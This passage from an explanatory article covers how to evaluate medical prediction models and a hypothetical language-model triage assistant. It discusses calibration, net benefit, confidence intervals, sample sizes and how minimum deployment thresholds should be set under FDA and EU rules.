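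American guidance is still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, covering evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026).

### What clinical researchers recommend

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a tumour is malignant. They recommend that every evaluation report four things:

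- AUROC, which here compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't.
- A calibration plot, which shows the actual share of patients with the condition at each level of predicted risk.
- A measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, over a range of decision thresholds.
- A plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition.

The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same four recommendations. The researchers prefer a calibration plot to a single number such as expected calibration error (ECE) because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. They also recommend separate plots for different patient groups as one way to check fairness.

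They warn against 15 of the 32 measures, including accuracy. Most of the 15 can give a model with the correct probabilities a worse score than a model with incorrect ones. Two others mix statistical performance with the value of decisions without properly accounting for the consequences of errors. The F1 score, a popular combination of two error measures, has both faults. The 15 also include sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that a model detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the model clears. The researchers accept these two if they are reported together, but only in addition to the four recommended items. Apart from AUROC, most of the FDA's examples are also measures that should only supplement those four.

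The paper's example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery if the estimated risk is at least 10%. This threshold implies that treating a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as unnecessary surgery does harm. Among 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its accuracy was 79%. If $TP$ is the number of correct warnings, $FP$ the number of false alarms, $N$ the number of patients and $t$ the threshold, then

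$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894}\cdot\frac{1}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

Giving every woman advanced surgery would score 0.43 and giving it to none would score 0, so the model helps a little at this threshold, which readers couldn't tell from an accuracy of 79%.

ADNEX had also underestimated risk, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, accuracy became markedly worse, but there was an improvement in every measure that gives its best expected score only to correct probabilities. Higher probabilities move more women above the 10% threshold, which detects more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose such a correction found 10 more cancers and added 60 false alarms. Accuracy would fall by almost six percentage points, so a developer who judged the correction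 by accuracy would reject it. But net benefit would rise slightly, because at this threshold it counts each detected cancer as worth nine false alarms.

Good statistical results aren't enough to show that a model is useful. Van Calster and colleagues say that claim needs a measure that includes the consequences of errors. They advise researchers to follow TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 version of a checklist for reporting the aims, methods, results and interpretation of prediction studies. They also recommend publishing the study plan in advance and sharing code and data where possible, to discourage researchers from choosing the most flattering measures afterwards.

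### A sample report for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort patients' messages into "see today" and "can wait". The model also states its confidence, and a nurse decides any case below 0.9. The hospital tests the model on 2,000 past messages from different patients, for which doctors have established the right answer. Of these messages, 200 are urgent. The hospital chose the 0.9 threshold before the test, using other messages. A minimal report might look like this, with invented results and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

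| What the report gives | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all messages | 90.0% (88.7% to 91.3%) |
| Coverage at the 0.9 threshold | 1,400 messages, or 70%; a nurse decides the other 600 |
| Errors on the 1,400 messages | 42, or 3.0% (2.1% to 3.9%) |
| Urgent patients among the 1,400 told to wait | 12 of 150, or 8% (4% to 12%) |
| Patients under 75, at or above the threshold | 1,150 answers, average confidence 97%, accuracy 98.0% |
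| Patients 75 and over, at or above the threshold | 250 answers, average confidence 97%, accuracy 92.4% |
| Five identical runs of every message | Always right on 86%, always wrong on 7%, mixed on 7% |
| Original message and five rewordings | Average accuracy 88%, right on all six versions for 80% |
| Worst errors | A description of each of the 12 urgent cases, with the outcome for the patient |

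The accuracy figure alone would be almost useless here. Only 200 of the 2,000 messages are urgent, so a program that told every patient to wait would also be right 90% of the time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

The error rate after referral is also misleading on its own. The assistant was wrong about only 3% of those 1,400 patients, but it told 8% of the urgent patients among them to wait. Most of its 42 errors were unnecessary same-day appointments, which do much less harm.

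The assistant is slightly underconfident for younger patients and overconfident by almost five points for older ones. These errors cancel out when the hospital combines the age groups, so average confidence and accuracy are both 97% across the 1,400 answers. The hospital could set a higher threshold for older patients or have a nurse read all their messages. A full report would include a calibration plot for each group over the whole range of confidence.

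In the repeated runs, the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong for 7% of the messages, so running the assistant several times could identify many of these cases. For another 7%, the advice is wrong every time, and only the confidence score or a person can catch the errors. The rewordings matter because patients describe the same symptoms in different ways. Someone with medical training has to check that the rewordings keep the meaning, because even a small change to a symptom could change the right answer.

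The report should also describe the test. In its draft, the FDA asks for the source of the data, the study sites, the number of cases, and how experts determined the right diagnosis. For a language model, the report should also give the exact version, prompt and settings, because changing any of these could affect the results. If the hospital compares two assistants, it should remember that ordinary calibration scores tend to favour the more accurate one, as Yang and colleagues found.

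### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital had tested only 200 messages and found 20 errors. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed error rate and $n$ the number of cases, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.04.$$

The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. A rival assistant with 14 errors on another 200 messages would have an interval of about 4% to 11%, so these results wouldn't be enough to tell which assistant was better.

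The interval is wider still for small groups. If 20 of the 200 patients were over 75 and the assistant made two errors on their messages, its observed error rate for them would also be 10%. The approximate formula is unreliable with so few errors, but an exact method gives an interval of about 1% to 32%, so the hospital would know very little about how well the assistant performs for older patients.

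Measuring a low error rate takes a far larger sample, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of errors. With 20 errors in 200 cases, the interval extends above and below the estimate by about 42% of its value. The hospital would need about 2,200 cases to estimate a 1% error rate with the same relative precision (an interval from about 0.6% to 1.4%), and about 9,500 to narrow the interval to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

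As the previous section showed, about 300 cases without an error are enough to show that an error rate is below 1%. But an assistant that meets this requirement could still usually fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A fairer test would use about 1,950 cases and allow up to 12 errors. An assistant with a 1% error rate would still pass only about 5% of the time, while one with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 80% of the time.

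Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule that the smaller outcome group should include at least 100 to 200 patients, though researchers now have more specific calculations for some models. If one message in ten is urgent, a test needs at least 1,000 to 2,000 messages to meet this rule. Including a larger share of urgent messages would reduce the total, but the hospital would then have to correct the overall accuracy and calibration for the artificial mix.

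Running the same cases repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Five runs of 200 messages produce 1,000 answers but still cover only 200 patients. Treating the answers as 1,000 separate cases would make the interval less than half as wide, which would be far too narrow if the assistant made the same errors every time. Treating several messages from one patient as separate cases can also make the interval too narrow.

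### Minimum thresholds and who sets them

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organizations require minimum scores before they move an agent from a restricted pilot into normal use, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. The requirements would depend on the task and rise with the agent's autonomy. A customer-service agent might need a minimum level of consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter limits on destructive actions. The researchers don't propose specific numbers.

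The triage assistant could be deployed in three stages. At first, a nurse would read every message and use the assistant's advice only as a second opinion, so the assistant would mainly need to avoid making the nurse's decisions worse. Next, it could schedule same-day appointments by itself, since a mistake would waste an appointment but wouldn't delay care. It could tell patients to wait without a nurse's approval only in the last stage, which would need the strictest limit on missed urgent cases.

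A limit should apply to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. If the hospital allowed the assistant to miss at most 10% of urgent cases, the test wouldn't show that the assistant meets the limit, because its observed miss rate is 8% but the interval extends to 12%. The hospital would have to test more urgent cases or keep a nurse involved.

Separate limits are safer than one limit on an average score. Suppose an organization scored two agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety and averaged the four. Rabanser and colleagues define the safety score as

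$$1 - \mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations},$$

with a severity of 1 for the worst violations and 0.25 for the mildest. One agent scores 0.80 on the first three properties but causes severe harm on 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99 and its average is 0.85. The other scores 0.78 on the first three and never breaks a rule, for an average of 0.835. The dangerous agent ranks higher.

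This is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint. But their safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits only the mildest violations, on 4% of tasks, scores 0.99, the same as the agent that causes severe harm on 1% of tasks. Severe failures therefore need a separate list and their own limit.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also argue that reporting results separately makes it easier for outsiders to see what a developer has prioritized. But someone still has to make a value judgement about how strict each limit should be. Suppose the hospital's nurses would miss 10 urgent cases and schedule 80 unnecessary appointments on the same 1,400 messages. The assistant misses 12 and schedules 30. It does less total harm than the nurses only if missing an urgent case is less than 25 times as bad as scheduling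 an unnecessary appointment. The test results can't show whether that is true, and some people would refuse to weigh a patient's life against the hospital's efficiency at all.

Even specialists disagree about such limits. When researchers discussed ADNEX with clinicians from different countries, the acceptable thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from a 5% to a 40% risk of cancer. Doctors who use the 5% threshold accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each woman with cancer whom they treat, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

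Under the AI Act, most providers may assess their own compliance, although some systems, including many medical devices, need an outside assessment. National authorities can also check products after they go on sale. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026, no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling specified what level of accuracy was "appropriate". They expect the European standards now in preparation to describe how to choose and document measures, but to leave the hardest judgements to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

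This gives a company that profits from selling a system considerable influence over how safe that system has to be. It would be better for the provider to publish the measurements, the regulator to set minimum requirements for the most serious harms, and the hospital to set stricter limits with its own doctors and patients. The hospital should decide on these limits before it sees the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a system that narrowly failed. It should also repeat the test at regular intervals and after the provider changes the model, because Rabanser and colleagues warn that reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions of use change.
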